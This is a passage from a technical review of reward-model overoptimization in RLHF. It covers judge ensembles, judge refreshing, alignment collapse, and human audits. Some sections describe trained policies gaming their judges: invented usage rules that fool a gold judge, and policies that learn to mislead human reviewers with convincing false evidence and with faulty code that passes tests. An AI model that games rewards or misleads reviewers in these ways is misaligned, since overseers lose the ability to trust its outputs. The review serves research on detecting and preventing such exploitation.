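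An accompanying proof covers majority votes, unanimous votes and any other rule under which an extra acceptance never counts against an answer. It assumes all the judges respond to the same underlying plausibility. As plausibility rises, each judge becomes more likely to accept, and so does the ensemble. Where every judge is almost certain to accept a wrong answer, no such rule will reject it. The proof doesn't apply if some judges decide on other grounds, such as by solving the problem themselves first.

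Judges in an ensemble can also share a tendency to reject correct answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. The researchers made the judges strict to discourage guessing, but the judges then rejected most correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia.

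The training data contained only twelve correct answers about former capitals. A majority vote of five judges from different developers, with 8 to 13 billion parameters, rejected ten or eleven of them. On questions that had not appeared in training, the policies learned to refuse 85 and 95 percent of the former capitals they had known. With a single Qwen judge of the same strictness, they had refused 82 and 98 percent, so the vote was hardly an improvement. Among four of the judges, when one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88 percent of the time. Requiring unanimous acceptance at the same thresholds could only have increased the rejections.

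### Leaving out disputed answers

A penalty for disagreement teaches the policy to avoid disputed answers, some of which may be good. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tried ignoring disputed answers instead in *Judging the Judges*. If two judges' ratings of an answer differ by more than a set fraction of the scale, the answer receives the average reward of the undisputed answers in its group. Its advantage in GRPO is then zero, so training makes it neither more nor less likely.

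Each policy had 4 billion parameters. The judges, which included DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were larger and scored answers with rubrics. The table gives the policies' scores on HealthBench, a test of medical advice scored here from 0 to 1.

| Judges used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean | 0.307 |
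| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean without disputed answers | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted mean | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted mean without disputed answers | 0.364 |

The weighted mean gives each judge a weight of 1/(1 + the variance of its likely ratings), so a more confident judge counts for more. Averaging alone did not beat the better judge in either pair, but leaving out the disputed answers did.

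The size of the benefit is less certain than it appears in the table. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 with no answers left out, 0.273 with 2 percent left out and 0.330 with 5 percent left out. There is no clear reason why leaving out 2 percent should hurt when leaving out 5 percent helps, so chance differences between training runs probably matter a good deal. GPT-4o mini also graded the benchmark, but the best ensemble still came first when a model from another developer regraded the answers. On difficult science questions with known answers, the ensemble's lead over the best single judge, 41.2 percent against 40.6, was not statistically significant.

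Leaving out disputed answers can't remove exploits that both judges score highly. Liu, Harrington and colleagues point out that it may also discard cases in which one judge correctly flagged a safety problem that the other missed.

### Merging judges into one model

Averaging parameters avoids the cost of running several judges. The best-known version, WARM, averages judges fine-tuned from the same starting model. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, compared it with a more elaborate method. They copied some of a model's layers eight times, trained the copies ("experts") together on preference data, and merged them into a single judge:

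merged parameters = αθ₀ + g₁θ₁ + … + g₇θ₇.

θ₀ belongs to an expert that was always active during training, and θ₁ to θ₇ belong to experts that the network used selectively. α was fixed at 0.75, and the other seven weights, which add up to 0.25, were learned.

With a 1.1-billion-parameter base model, PPO against the merged judges generally produced higher scores from the 13-billion-parameter gold judge than PPO against WARM or against four-judge ensembles that used the mean, lowest or penalized mean score. Gold scores for policies trained against the merged judges still peaked and then declined, but they stayed well above those for policies trained against an ordinary judge.

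The small judges in this comparison were weak. On one standard set of helpfulness comparisons, the ordinary judge agreed with the human labels 44.6 percent of the time, worse than guessing, and the best merged judge reached 57.6 percent. The merged judge's advantage might be smaller if the judges were better. Merging also seems a poor way to gain diversity, because the merged copies share their pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues found that different pretraining helped most.

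### Several small judges or one larger judge

Five judges need about five times the computing power of one judge of the same size, although they can run in parallel. The detailed results in *Helping or Herding?* allow a direct comparison with using that computing power for one larger judge. Each group in the table averages the scores of five judges that differ in pretraining. The win rates are for best-of-n against the starting policy, with 64 samples for summaries and 32 for the assistant. The reinforcement-learning columns give the larger evaluator's score at the best KL penalty tested.

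| Judges | Total parameters | Summaries, win rate (%) | Summaries, reinforcement learning | Assistant, win rate (%) | Assistant, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 220 million | 0.22 billion | 68.5 | −0.40 | 72.7 | 1.43 |
| Five, 220 million | 1.1 billion | 72.1 | −0.34 | 75.2 | 1.75 |
| One, 770 million | 0.77 billion | 79.2 | 1.51 | 75.9 | 1.83 |
| Five, 770 million | 3.85 billion | 85.0 | 2.04 | 79.2 | 2.29 |
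| One, 3 billion | 3 billion | 85.3 | 1.73 | 77.9 | 2.32 |
| Five, 3 billion | 15 billion | 90.0 | 2.37 | 81.6 | 2.65 |

An ensemble of five judges beat a single judge of the same size as its members in every setting. But one judge with 770 million parameters beat five with 220 million each, despite having fewer parameters in total, and the gap was very large for summaries under reinforcement learning. Five judges with 770 million parameters each did about as well as one with 3 billion, except on summaries under reinforcement learning, where the ensemble was clearly better.

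Pretraining five models is also expensive. When the five 770-million-parameter judges differed only in fine-tuning, they did worse than the single 3-billion-parameter judge in all four columns, though only slightly in some. A developer who can't pretrain several models would probably do better with the larger judge. The evaluator was trained on the same data as the judges, so it may have missed exploits that they all rewarded.

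*DecomposeRL* (2026) trained a policy to check factual claims, replacing a 32-billion-parameter judge with eight specially trained judges of 400 million parameters each. Computing time fell from 240 GPU-hours to 48, plus about 24 to train the small judges once. Average accuracy on the main tests fell from 86.3 to 85.8 percent. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having eight judges from the benefit of training them for the task.

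*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) sampled eight verdicts from the same model. With added grading criteria, a smaller model scored 81.5 percent on RewardBench 2, matching eight verdicts from a larger model at about a quarter of the cost. The test was static, with no policy optimized against the judge. Repeated verdicts from one model average out its random variation but not its systematic errors, so the result is weak evidence of resistance to exploitation.

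A well-trained small judge can also outperform an ensemble of large ones on static tests. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 88.6 percent across seven benchmarks, compared with 86.0 percent for the combined verdicts of the large models that helped label its training data. The large models did better on two benchmarks that emphasize correctness.

None of these newer studies compared policies trained against several small judges with policies trained against one larger judge that takes the same total judging time. The single-judge results of Xie and colleagues suggest that such a test would be affordable. Their small probe took about a tenth of the larger judge's time and produced the better policy, which scored 0.643 against 0.594. Labelling the probe's training data cost about $2.43. Ten such probes would take roughly as much judging time as the larger judge,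 but Xie and colleagues did not try combining them.

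## Trials of retraining the judge on fresh outputs

An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share, but retraining the judge on new labels can, provided the labeller notices the error. Refreshing a judge means labelling the policy's current outputs and retraining the judge on those labels. The pipelines built on PairRM generated new answers in every round but never retrained the judge.

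### The refresh loop

A refresh is meant to keep the judge accurate as the policy's answers drift away from those the judge trained on. It repeats four steps:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. People, or a gold judge in a simulation, label the better answer in each pair.
3. The developer retrains the judge on the new pairs, with or without the old ones.
4. The policy trains against the new judge, either continuing from where it stopped or restarting from its original parameters.

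The judge can learn from the labels only about features that still differ between the two answers in a pair. If a policy pads only some answers, the labeller can mark those down, but once it pads every answer in the same way, the labels contain little information about padding. The Llama policy in Liu and colleagues' runs had reached this point with its invented usage rules, which appeared in every answer they inspected. Retraining the judge early, or pairing new answers with some from the starting policy, should avoid the problem.

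### A prediction for repeated rounds

Gao and colleagues ran no repeated rounds, but they worked out what their law for reinforcement learning implies about them. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh judge for each. Every round then covers d/k and adds

(d/k)(α − β log(d/k))

to the gold score. Adding up the k rounds gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k),

which is βd log k more than a single round over the same distance. With four rounds, the bonus is about 1.39βd.

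This derivation assumes that distances add across rounds and that α and β stay constant. The first assumption has some support, because the KL divergence in their runs grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The second is less plausible, because it implies that every round is as productive as the first, however much the policy has already improved.

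With the earlier made-up coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round reaches a maximum gain of 1.36 at d = 2.7. Four rounds covering the same total distance would gain 3.24, and four rounds that each covered that distance would gain 5.44. Under the formula, the gain grows without limit as the number of rounds, k, increases. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds, because the law for a fixed judge breaks down over very short distances.

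The formula also implies that long rounds remain unsafe even when the judge is refreshed between them. With the same coefficients, a round does more harm than good if it covers a distance of more than 7.4, and the losses from several such rounds add up. Refreshing also does not recover what is lost to random errors in the judge's scores, which Gao and colleagues associate with α.

### Four rounds with very small judges

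Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the retraining loop with pointwise judges of 70 and 160 million parameters and a policy of 410 million. A gold judge with 7 billion parameters labelled about 1,000 new pairs per round. In each of four rounds, the policy trained for 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty, which did little to prevent overoptimization. The researchers ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds, and one with four.

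In the first round, the gold score dropped sharply and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from their original parameters kept positive gold scores at high divergences. The gap between the small judge's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round.

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using the labels. Keeping all of them worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Drawing an equal share from every round, so that the total stayed constant, did slightly better than using only the newest labels.

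Part of the advantage of keeping everything probably comes from having more data. By the fourth round, that judge was trained on about 4,000 pairs instead of 1,000, and judges in the 2022 simulations needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than guessing. The study did not include a judge trained on 4,000 pairs from the starting policy alone, which would have been a useful comparison. But the two methods that kept the amount of data constant also improved greatly on the first round's results, so the freshness of the labels must have helped too.

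Combining judges from different rounds was less useful. With 70-million-parameter judges, averaging their scores or parameters did no better than using the newest judge alone. By the fourth round, using the mean or lowest score from 160-million-parameter judges came close to the results of keeping all labels.

Results depended heavily on where the policy started each round. Restarting it in every round was the most reliable choice, although this discards the previous round's training and limits how far the policy can improve. When the policy instead continued from where it had stopped, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round from parameters partway between the previous round's start and end. Gold scores then improved steadily on average, but runs that had badly overoptimized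 did not recover. A better judge doesn't undo what the policy has already learned, and it has few alternatives to reward if the policy has stopped varying its answers.

Gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every configuration. Average scores understated this overoptimization. The mismatch between the full distributions of the small judge's scores and the gold judge's scores grew again at high divergences in every round.

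There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that repeated retraining always converges. Wolf and colleagues call a judge stable if retraining it on the outputs of a policy optimized against it would produce the same judge. Known proofs that retraining reaches a stable judge require that small changes in the judge cause only small changes in the policy's outputs, a condition that reinforcement learning often violates.

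The gold judge in this study both supplied the labels and measured the results, so retraining on its fresh labels could not correct or reveal the gold judge's own errors. Similarly, fresh labels from Liu and colleagues' gold judge would not have helped against the invented usage rules, because those rules fooled that gold judge.

### How retraining can keep errors alive

The policy's answers determine which of the judge's errors the new labels can correct. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this can defeat the purpose of retraining, a result they call alignment collapse. An ordinary policy moves toward whatever the current judge overrates. New labels correct the judge there, but by then the policy may be moving toward other answers that the judge still overrates. A judge too small to represent true quality may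 also be able to fit the new labels only by getting other answers wrong.

They trace the problem to something that ordinary training leaves out. A policy's answers earn a reward now, but they also enter the judge's training data and so change its later scores. A policy that took both effects into account would maximize

effective reward = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y).

Here r(x, y) is the judge's score for answer y to prompt x, I(x, y) is how the judge's parameters would shift if that answer had slightly more weight in the retraining data, and g is the direction of parameter change that would raise the judge's average score for the policy's answers fastest. The product of I(x, y) and g, called the steering term, estimates how much the answer would raise or lower the policy's future scores by changing the judge. When the new labels are accurate, the term is usually negative for answers the judge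 overrates, because retraining lowers their scores, and usually positive for answers it underrates.

Calculating the exact term takes too much computation for a large network, so Gauthier and colleagues approximate it by considering only how training on an answer would change that answer's own score. They tested one version that needs a true label for every candidate answer, which would rarely be practical, and another that needs no extra labels. The second version uses the judge's last update to estimate which answers it overrates. If the update reduced the judge's preference for an answer over a reference answer, the judge was probably overrating it.

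In a controlled experiment, the "policy" was a point in a ten-dimensional space, and true quality had a single sharp peak. The judge was a tiny network with two layers of 32 units. Each of the 4,000 rounds added five new samples, and the judge trained on the 50 most recent. Under ordinary retraining, the policy first approached the peak and then drifted away. With the correction that used true quality, the policy converged on the peak.

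Gauthier and colleagues also ran a test with language models. The policy was a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, and the judge was a small DeBERTa model with only its final layer trainable. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight answers to one prompt and trained on the answer with the highest score. The judge then trained on a comparison between that answer and one from a frozen model. Afterwards, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model compared the trained policies on 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods.

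| Correction | Wins | Losses to ordinary retraining | Ties | Win rate without ties (%) | Win rate with ties as half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses true labels to choose answers | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2 | 61.3 |
| Uses only the judge's last update | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6 | 52.5 |

The version that a developer could use has a small advantage that is only just statistically significant (p = 0.03, one-sided), and the whole experiment used a single random seed. The estimate of whether the judge was overrating an answer was fairly good, agreeing with the true labels about 93 percent of the time.

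The larger advantage is hard to interpret because an answer's true quality was defined as the probability that a frozen copy of the starting policy assigned to its text. A correction that queries this copy on every candidate may therefore work partly by keeping the policy close to its starting point, much as a KL penalty does. The comparisons also left out the untrained policy, so they show that the correction helped, but not that ordinary retraining had made the policy worse.

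The theory also has a limitation. Its steering term favours answers that will raise the judge's later scores, which is harmless only if the labels are accurate. If an answer fools the labeller, retraining will raise the judge's score for similar answers, and the steering term would further reward the policy for writing them.

### Why the two studies disagree

Wolf and colleagues found that retraining steadily improved the judge, while Gauthier and colleagues found that it could fail completely. Their setups differed in almost every way.

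| | Wolf and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues, controlled test | Gauthier and colleagues, language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 4 | 4,000 | 500 |
| New labels per round | About 1,000 | 5 | 1 |
| Labels used for retraining | All, an equal share from each round, or the newest | The latest 50 | The newest |
| Judge in each round | Retrained from the same starting point | Trained further | Trained further |
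| Policy in each round | Restarted, in the best version | Continued | Continued |

Gauthier and colleagues varied two of these conditions in the controlled test, with five random seeds each. Enlarging the judge's layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse, as did keeping every label, even with the small judge. Keeping the latest 500 labels instead of the latest 50 did not reliably help. The policy moved slowly, so even 500 samples probably came from a small region around its current position.

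An invented example shows why a retrained judge needs both its old labels and enough capacity to fit them. Suppose answers improve with length up to 300 words and then get worse, but the judge can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. The first labels cover answers of 100 to 200 words, so the judge learns to reward length, and the policy overshoots to between 400 and 500 words. Labels on these answers favour the shorter ones. If the judge retrains only on the new labels, it penalizes length, the policy makes answers too short, and the cycle starts again. If it retrains on all the labels, the two sets roughly cancel out and it has no preference about length. Only a judge that has all the labels and can represent a score that rises and then falls with length will learn that the best length is in between.

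However, judge capacity can't be the whole explanation, because the 70-million-parameter judges improved with every round despite being a hundredth the size of their gold judge. Label retention can't fully explain it either, because policies that restarted in every round did much better by the fourth round even when the judge used only the newest labels.

The clearest evidence comes from Wolf and colleagues, who compared policies that restarted with policies that continued, using the same method of sampling labels from past rounds. The restarted policies improved every time, while the continued ones failed to recover. The continued runs most closely match the experiments of Gauthier and colleagues, whose policies never restarted, and there the studies largely agree.

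Neither study tested whether restarting the policy would prevent a collapse over hundreds of rounds. A developer who wants to refresh a small judge should keep the old labels, retrain the judge from its original parameters and restart the policy. If restarting is impractical, stopping each round early matters more, because later rounds may not repair the damage from earlier ones. This evidence comes only from pointwise judges.

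### Judging newer and stronger models

Pairwise rankers also become less accurate as the models they judge improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained rankers with 8 and 24 billion parameters on answers to olympiad-style maths problems. Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. Older models, such as Gemma 2 and Qwen2, solved 17 to 26 percent of the problems, and newer ones, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, solved 42 to 50 percent.

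A ranker got credit for a pair only if it picked the correct answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25 percent. The table shows how rankers trained with DPO scored on problems they had not seen. The tests with old and new answers used the same problems, so a difference in problem difficulty can't explain the results.

| Ranker | Trained on old answers, tested on old (%) | Trained on old answers, tested on new (%) | Then trained further on new answers, tested on new (%) | Trained from scratch on new answers, tested on new (%) |
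|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 39.4 | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral, 8B | 56.4 | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral, 24B | 68.6 | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

Every ranker was less accurate on the newer models' answers, and training from scratch on those answers raised accuracy by more than it had fallen. Accuracy also fell in every case with two other training methods, and training on new answers always improved it, though by at most 2 points when the rankers only imitated correct verdicts. The losses were smaller on a broader set of multiple-choice questions.

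The full results show the largest gain, 7.6 points, for the 8-billion-parameter Ministral trained with a combined method, and a gain of 4.4 points for the 24-billion-parameter ranker trained with DPO. The paper's text instead attributes the 7.6-point gain to the 24-billion-parameter ranker. In maths, there is little sign that larger rankers benefit more from fresh data.

Singh and colleagues also conclude that, for two of the three rankers, further training on new answers works nearly as well as restarting from the original parameters. Their full results don't support this, since both rankers remained about 4 points behind with further training. That training ran for about 1,000 steps, compared with 2,800 for restarting, which may account for the difference. Until someone compares the two methods with equal amounts of training, restarting seems the safer choice.

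Refreshed rankers remained useful for older models. On old answers, DPO-trained rankers that had learned only from new answers scored from 2.3 points lower to 0.7 points higher than those trained on old answers. This matters if the policy restarts in every round, because the refreshed judge must then also score answers from early in training.

Having seen the questions in training improved accuracy more than training on fresh answers did. The 24-billion-parameter ranker trained on new answers scored 79.1 percent on further answers to questions from its training data, but 69.7 percent on unfamiliar questions. Developers often use separate prompts for the judge and the policy, as Wolf and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did. Labelling some answers to the policy's training prompts might therefore make the judge considerably more accurate while the policy trains.

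No policy trained against these rankers, so the newer models' wrong answers were ordinary mistakes by stronger problem-solvers. A policy that had learned to exploit a ranker would probably reduce the ranker's accuracy further.

### Refreshing judges in production

Meta was regularly updating its judges by 2023. *Llama 2*, its report on a family of open chat models, describes how people labelled new comparisons in weekly batches, more than a million in all. Before each round of tuning, the team collected labels on answers from the latest version of the model, because a judge's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it was trained on. Both the judges and the chat models improved as the data grew. This is encouraging but doesn't isolate the effect of fresh labels, since the total number of labels was also rising.

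*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) measures more directly how quickly a judge goes out of date. It describes repeated improvements to conversational models in production, with a pointwise judge that the team retrained on each new batch of preferences. On batches collected after its training, a judge agreed with the preferences only about 55 to 60 percent of the time for one kind of chat data and 50 to 55 percent for interactive chats, where guessing would score 50 percent.

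Adding a batch to the training data consistently raised the judge's accuracy on that batch, while its accuracy on older batches stayed the same or rose slightly. Some of the low accuracy on future batches probably reflects preferences that are inherently hard to predict. Even so, last month's judge would have provided a very weak training signal.

Lambert notes that the need for fresh labels is not well documented, even though many companies' reports describe several rounds of labelling and training. In practice, "fresh" answers often come from the same family of models rather than the exact version in training. Companies have good reasons to refresh their judges, but their reports include no controlled comparison with an unchanged judge.

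### Looking for errors before the policy finds them

Retraining the judge on fresh outputs normally corrects an error only after the policy has started to exploit it. An alternative is to search for answers the judge gets wrong and retrain it on those in advance. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) developed such a method, REFORM, in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, and tested it mainly with a 7-billion-parameter pointwise judge.

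One method for finding bad answers that the judge overrates starts by training a model on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write bad answers. At each step, the search considers only this model's most probable tokens and favours the one that gives the unfinished answer the judge's highest score. The result should be a fluent bad answer with an undeservedly high score. To find good answers that the judge underrates, the method steers a model trained on the normal preferences toward low scores.

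They apply this search to the 5 percent of training pairs that the judge already ranks most confidently, which earlier work found strongly influence what a judge learns. If a new bad answer scores higher than the original good one, or a new good answer scores lower than the original bad one, they add the pair to the training data with the correct label. They then retrain the judge from scratch. The extra pairs enlarge the two datasets, both largely about harmful answers, by only about 10 percent.

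Pathmanathan and Huang tested the judges on answers with added padding, capital letters, repetition or misspellings. On average, the retrained judges lost less accuracy than ordinary ones, but they did slightly worse with capital letters. Accuracy on unaltered answers fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these drops could easily be due to chance.

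Policies optimized against the retrained judge were about as good as those optimized against the original, or slightly better, according to a Gemini model that rated how harmful their answers were. The test was mild because best-of-n used only 16 samples and the PPO runs stopped early. The experiments therefore don't show whether the judge would withstand the long training that broke Liu and colleagues' judges.

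The method needs no new human labels because it assumes that the model trained on reversed preferences writes bad answers. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked a sample of the answers, and some did not fit their intended category. Where the assumption fails, retraining teaches the judge a new error. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest using the search to choose which answers people label.

This kind of search may also miss the errors that matter most, because it covers what two specially trained models are likely to write, and the policy in training may drift toward different outputs. The researchers ran only one round and do not claim to find every type of error. In *Checking the Checkers*, a second search still found texts that fooled the hardened judges, so a developer would probably have to repeat the search as well as the ordinary refresh.

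## Human audits and other held-out checks

When a developer updates a judge with new human labels, those labels can no longer be used as an independent test of whether the policy has improved. A held-out audit is a separate check by people or other evaluators whose verdicts never enter the reward, either directly or through the labels that train the judge.

### Keeping an audit held out

An audit also loses its independence if developers consult it too often. Whenever they keep the checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) with the best audit result, they select partly for luck and partly for whatever the auditors overlook. Suppose reviewers compare 20 checkpoints with the starting policy, using 100 prompts for each, and all 20 are only as good as that policy. The best of the 20 will still win about 59 percent of its comparisons on average.

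*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that reusing held-out data easily leads to overfitting when each new test depends on earlier results. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) suggests that the worst case allowed by theory is uncommon in practice. Even if human votes never enter a reward, publishing only the best of many variants still inflates the score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private model variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4.

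One safeguard is to limit what the audit reveals. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes production systems in which one model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions to raise the second model's score. The rewriting model never saw the held-out cases, and the system extracted only the overall pass rate from them. Because a pass rate doesn't show why a case failed, a developer who wants to study exploits in detail needs a second set of prompts for that purpose, and a final set that nobody consults until training is over.

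### Comparing checkpoints blind

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports an early human audit, in which people rated summaries from policies trained with different KL penalties. Light optimization improved the ratings, but further optimization lowered them. Under heavy optimization, the judge's predictions eventually became negatively correlated with human preferences.

A workable audit of a single training run could follow four steps:

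1. Before training, the developer sets aside prompts that neither the judge nor the policy will train on, chooses which checkpoints to audit and writes down a stopping rule.
2. At each checkpoint, reviewers compare the policy's answers with those from the last checkpoint that passed. They see the answers in random order, without the judge's scores or any sign of which policy wrote which.
3. Reviewers separately read a random sample of outputs and the outputs that the judge scored highest, looking for exploits.
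4. The developer applies the stopping rule and, if training stops, returns to the last checkpoint that passed.

With 200 comparisons and no ties, a reasonable rule is to stop training if the new checkpoint wins 85 or fewer. If the two checkpoints are equally good, this rule has about a 2 percent chance of stopping training by mistake at each audit, and about an 18 percent chance over ten audits. If the new checkpoint's true win rate is 40 percent, the rule catches the decline about 79 percent of the time.

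Slow declines are harder to catch. A true win rate of 47 percent triggers the rule only about 11 percent of the time. But after five such declines in a row, the newest checkpoint would beat the original only 35 percent of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. Reviewers should also compare each checkpoint with a fixed early one. It also makes sense to stop training if the judge's score keeps rising over two audits while reviewers see no improvement, and to pause whenever they confirm an exploit.

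Some flaws are visible only across many outputs. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, for example, nearly all the stories opened with the same line. Reviewers looking for exploits should therefore read answers from the same checkpoint together.

### How many outputs to read

If a share p of outputs contains an exploit, the chance of seeing at least one in n random outputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance, n must be at least

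log(0.05) / log(1 − p).

This assumes that reviewers recognize every exploit they read, which is optimistic. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a model's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44 percent of the errors planted in the assessments and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the correct assessments. If reviewers recognize a share s of exploits, p in the formula becomes p × s.

| Outputs that contain an exploit | Outputs to read if reviewers recognize every exploit | Outputs to read if they recognize 44 percent |
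|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 | 135 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 680 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 6,807 |

False alarms also add work, because someone has to check the flagged outputs again. If 1 percent of 680 outputs contained exploits, such reviewers would flag about 3 real exploits and 67 harmless outputs.

The same formula shows the limits of an audit that finds no exploits. If reviewers who miss nothing read 299 outputs and find no exploit, the developer can be fairly confident that exploits make up less than 1 percent of outputs. But a policy that writes a million answers could still produce thousands of exploits.

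Reviewers can find high-scoring exploits much faster by reading the outputs the judge scores highest than by reading a random sample. Suppose exploits make up 1 percent of outputs and the judge ranks all of them in its top 5 percent. One in five of those top outputs is then an exploit, and reading 14 gives a 95 percent chance of seeing one. With a pairwise ranker, reviewers can read the winner of each group instead. The method works best early in training, because scores no longer help once nearly every answer earns the maximum, as happened in many of Liu and colleagues' runs. It also can't show how common an exploit is, so reviewers still need the random sample.

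Planted errors are useful for estimating s, but *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites evidence that they can overstate how well reviewers detect errors. It also notes that people tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. An audit in which a third of the outputs contain planted errors is therefore a poor guide to how well the same reviewers would find an exploit that appears in one output out of a thousand.

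Sample size matters most for rare exploits. A single answer is enough to reveal an exploit as common as the invented usage rules in Liu and colleagues' runs, if a person reads it closely enough to notice that the rule is false.

### What reviewers miss

The best-known evidence that training can teach a model to mislead human reviewers comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO on two tasks. In the first, the policy answered a question about a long story by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The reward came from a judge trained on human evaluations of such arguments in one version, and from a judge trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena in another. Both judges were pointwise. In the second task, the policy wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed two simple tests,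 so no learned judge was involved.

Thirty-five reviewers had three minutes to assess each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. They didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers used 250 questions per task.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Reviewers' error rate, before and after (%) | Wrong answers accepted, before and after (%) |
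|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific judge | 6.0 | 42.9, 58.5 | 41.0, 65.1 |
| Stories, general judge | 9.4 | 40.8, 48.2 | 46.7, 70.2 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3, 45.7 | 29.6, 47.9 |

Training hardly changed how often the policies were right. With the task-specific judge, the reviewers' error rate ended up above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since reviewers used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs after the policies were trained than before. The trained policies invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the reviewers wrote.

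A later reanalysis casts doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the judges never received the story. The policy received only the beginning, which in about 86 to 88 percent of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. So the policy had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the judge could reward little except how plausible an argument sounded.

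When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and switched to a newer policy that reasoned first, accuracy with the general judge reached about 72 percent, compared with about 50 percent in the original. With the newer policy and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human evaluators also work under constraints.

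The 2024 results are therefore weak evidence of how often standard training teaches a policy to mislead people, but better evidence of what happens to an audit once a policy has learned to do so, because the reviewers did accept more wrong answers. If reviewers catch only 30 percent of exploits, as they did of wrong answers after training with the general judge, the number of outputs they need to review rises from the 299 in the table above to 998. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 166 hours.

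*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, more than 80 percent of answers received the top satisfaction rating, but unverified claims, empty rhetoric and other misleading language became more common. Satisfaction ratings are therefore a poor way to audit whether answers are true.

Reviewers also miss errors that no policy has learned to hide. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted defects in a coding agent's work and asked 36 people to check it. When the code passed the visible tests, participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 defects. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the failures that had a rating, so confidence ratings would not have identified the bad reviews. Successful reviews took 10.8 minutes on average and failed ones took 5.8, though part of the difference is presumably time spent fixing the defect.

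Skill seems to matter as well. Advanced programmers resolved 57 percent of the hidden defects and beginners 17 percent, though those groups had only seven and six people. An audit should probably use fewer, slower reviews by qualified people and require reviewers to record the evidence for each verdict, such as a test they ran or a source they checked.

### Whether reviewers should see a model's opinion

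People remain useful as auditors partly because their mistakes differ from those of models. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as detecting deception and unsafe plans. Groups of three people, deciding by plurality vote, were right 62.5 percent of the time, and a Claude Sonnet model 65.3 percent. On 12.7 percent of the items, the people were right and the model was wrong. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and a Gemini model.

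Much of this advantage disappeared when people saw a model's suggestions. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, human accuracy was 36.7 percent without help and 20.6 percent when people saw Sonnet's top three answers with reasons. The pattern was similar with a different form of help from Gemini. Accuracy rose on questions the models got right, so average accuracy hardly changed. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause. Still, audits are meant to catch what models miss, so it seems wise to have reviewers record a verdict before they see a model's.

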